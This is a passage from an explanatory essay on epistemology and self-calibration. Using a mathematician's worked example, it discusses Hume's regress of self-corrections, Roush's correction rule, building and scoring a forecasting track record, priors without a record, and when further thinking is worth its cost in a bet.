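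Suppose the mathematician has corrected 90% to 75%. She sometimes makes mistakes when working out such corrections, so perhaps she should correct this one, and then correct the new correction. In 1739 David Hume argued that if we followed only the rules of reason, we would keep making such corrections until we had no beliefs left.

Multiplying her credence by 0.9 at every round seems to support Hume, but it is the wrong correction. She would keep only 12% of her credence after twenty rounds, and a credence near 0 would make her almost certain that the claim is false. The same argument would make her almost certain that its negation is false too. The formula for someone who is right 90% of the time takes a credence of 90% to 82%, then to 75.6%, and eventually towards 50%, which is better than Hume's result but would still erase everything she had learned.

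Roush's rule doesn't require this, because the correction depends on how good her evidence about the curve is. If she merely thinks she may have misjudged the curve, she has no reason to move her credence up rather than down. If she thinks 75% is equally likely to be five points too high or five points too low, she averages 70% and 80% and stays at 75%. To correct it again, she needs evidence that her corrections tend to err in one direction, and few people have kept a record of their corrections. Even if she had such evidence at every round, the corrections might shrink. If they were 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, a credence of 90% would never drop below 70%.

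The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a more general reply, citing a 2012 chapter by Roush, Kelty Allen and Ian Herbert among others. Perhaps we should never have expected to doubt everything at once, because a person has to rely on some of her reasoning to find fault with the rest. The encyclopedia describes this as an active area of research, and the reply will not satisfy a determined sceptic. But the mathematician only wants to know whether to move from 75%, and the lack of further evidence is enough to decide that.

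### Keeping score

To build a record, she should write down each forecast as a probability before she starts work, along with what would settle the question. She should also keep the questions she gives up on, because those are probably harder than the ones she finishes, and leaving them out will make her look more accurate than she is. She needs to check her forecasts against something other than her own confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a doctor who has reason to doubt himself but marks each of his diagnoses as correct because he felt sure of it. He soon has a perfect record that is no evidence of his accuracy.

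The mathematician can learn how to use the forecasts by scoring them. The table shows scores under the squared penalty for the 1,000 questions she worked through, with her verdict as the outcome. Lower scores are better.

| What she does with the intuition | Credence in a "yes" verdict after expecting "yes" | Credence after expecting "no" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it as certain | 100% | 0% | 0.27 |
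| Ignores it | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Counts it twice | 75% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Counts it once | 53% | 11% | 0.17 |

The forecaster does worse by treating her intuition as certain than by ignoring it, even though it contains real information. If she learned only that her hunches scored badly, she might give them up when she just needed to trust them less.

A short record gives only a rough estimate of her real rate. With 20 "yes" forecasts, the share that come true will typically differ from that rate by about 11 points, and with 200 by about 3.5. A common correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which treats every rate as equally likely at the start. If 8 of her first 10 forecasts were right, this gives 9 out of 12, or 75%. Garrabrant and his colleagues designed programs, called logical inductors, that give probabilities to mathematical claims. These programs also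 learn from records, by giving more weight to prediction methods that have done well.

### Without a track record

Someone with no track record should start from how similar questions have usually turned out. That would have been a better guide for the students with the insight problems than their own feelings were. She can then adjust her estimate a little toward her intuition, depending on how likely she thinks the intuition is to be reliable.

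Suppose 30% of the questions get a "yes" verdict. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her intuition is as good as the mathematician's and a 50% chance that it is worthless, coming out "yes" half the time whatever the verdict. She should expect her intuition to be "yes" for 65% of the questions with a "yes" verdict and 40% of those with a "no" verdict. A "yes" intuition should therefore raise her probability of a "yes" verdict from 30% to about 41%, less than halfway to the mathematician's 53%.

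She may build a track record quickly, as the guesser could with numbers her friend had factored, if the test questions are of the same kind as her own. If no such questions exist, and she doesn't know how often the answer to questions like hers is yes, she may have to settle for a range of credences.

### When to think further

A person can often do the work and reach a verdict instead of relying on a forecast of it. Whether she should depends on how the verdict would change what she does. Suppose the mathematician, who has a 53% chance of reaching a "yes" verdict, can accept a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true and loses $100 if it is false. If she accepts now, she gains about $5 on average. If she first spends an evening on the question, she will accept only after a "yes" verdict, which is right 90% of the time and makes the bet worth $80 to her. Given her 53% chance of reaching "yes",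 this plan is worth about $43. The evening's work therefore adds about $37, and she should do it if she values her evening at less than that. If the stakes were $1, the work would add only 37 cents.

If she were already 95% sure of a "yes" verdict, she could accept at once and gain $72 on average. Working out the answer first would raise her average gain only to $76, so she should pay at most $4 to do it.

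Being unsure is not enough to make thinking worthwhile. Suppose her credence is again 53%, but she would lose only $10 if the claim were false. Even if she concluded "no", her credence would be 10%, because she is wrong 10% of the time, and at 10% she would still gain a dollar on average by taking the bet. She would accept the bet whatever she concluded, so the evening's work is worth nothing.

The value of the evening's work also depends on how reliable her verdicts are. If only 60% of them were right, the evening would be worth about $9 in the $100 bet instead of $37. Someone whose further thinking mostly strengthens her initial opinion should be reluctant to spend more time on it. She might do better to ask a colleague, or to spend the evening looking for reasons she is wrong.

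The mathematician can work all this out because she has made up convenient numbers. A chess player with ten seconds left can't, because the calculation would use up the time it was meant to save. She has to rely on habit to decide how long to think about a position, and she can improve that habit between games by checking whether the moves she thought about longer were any better.
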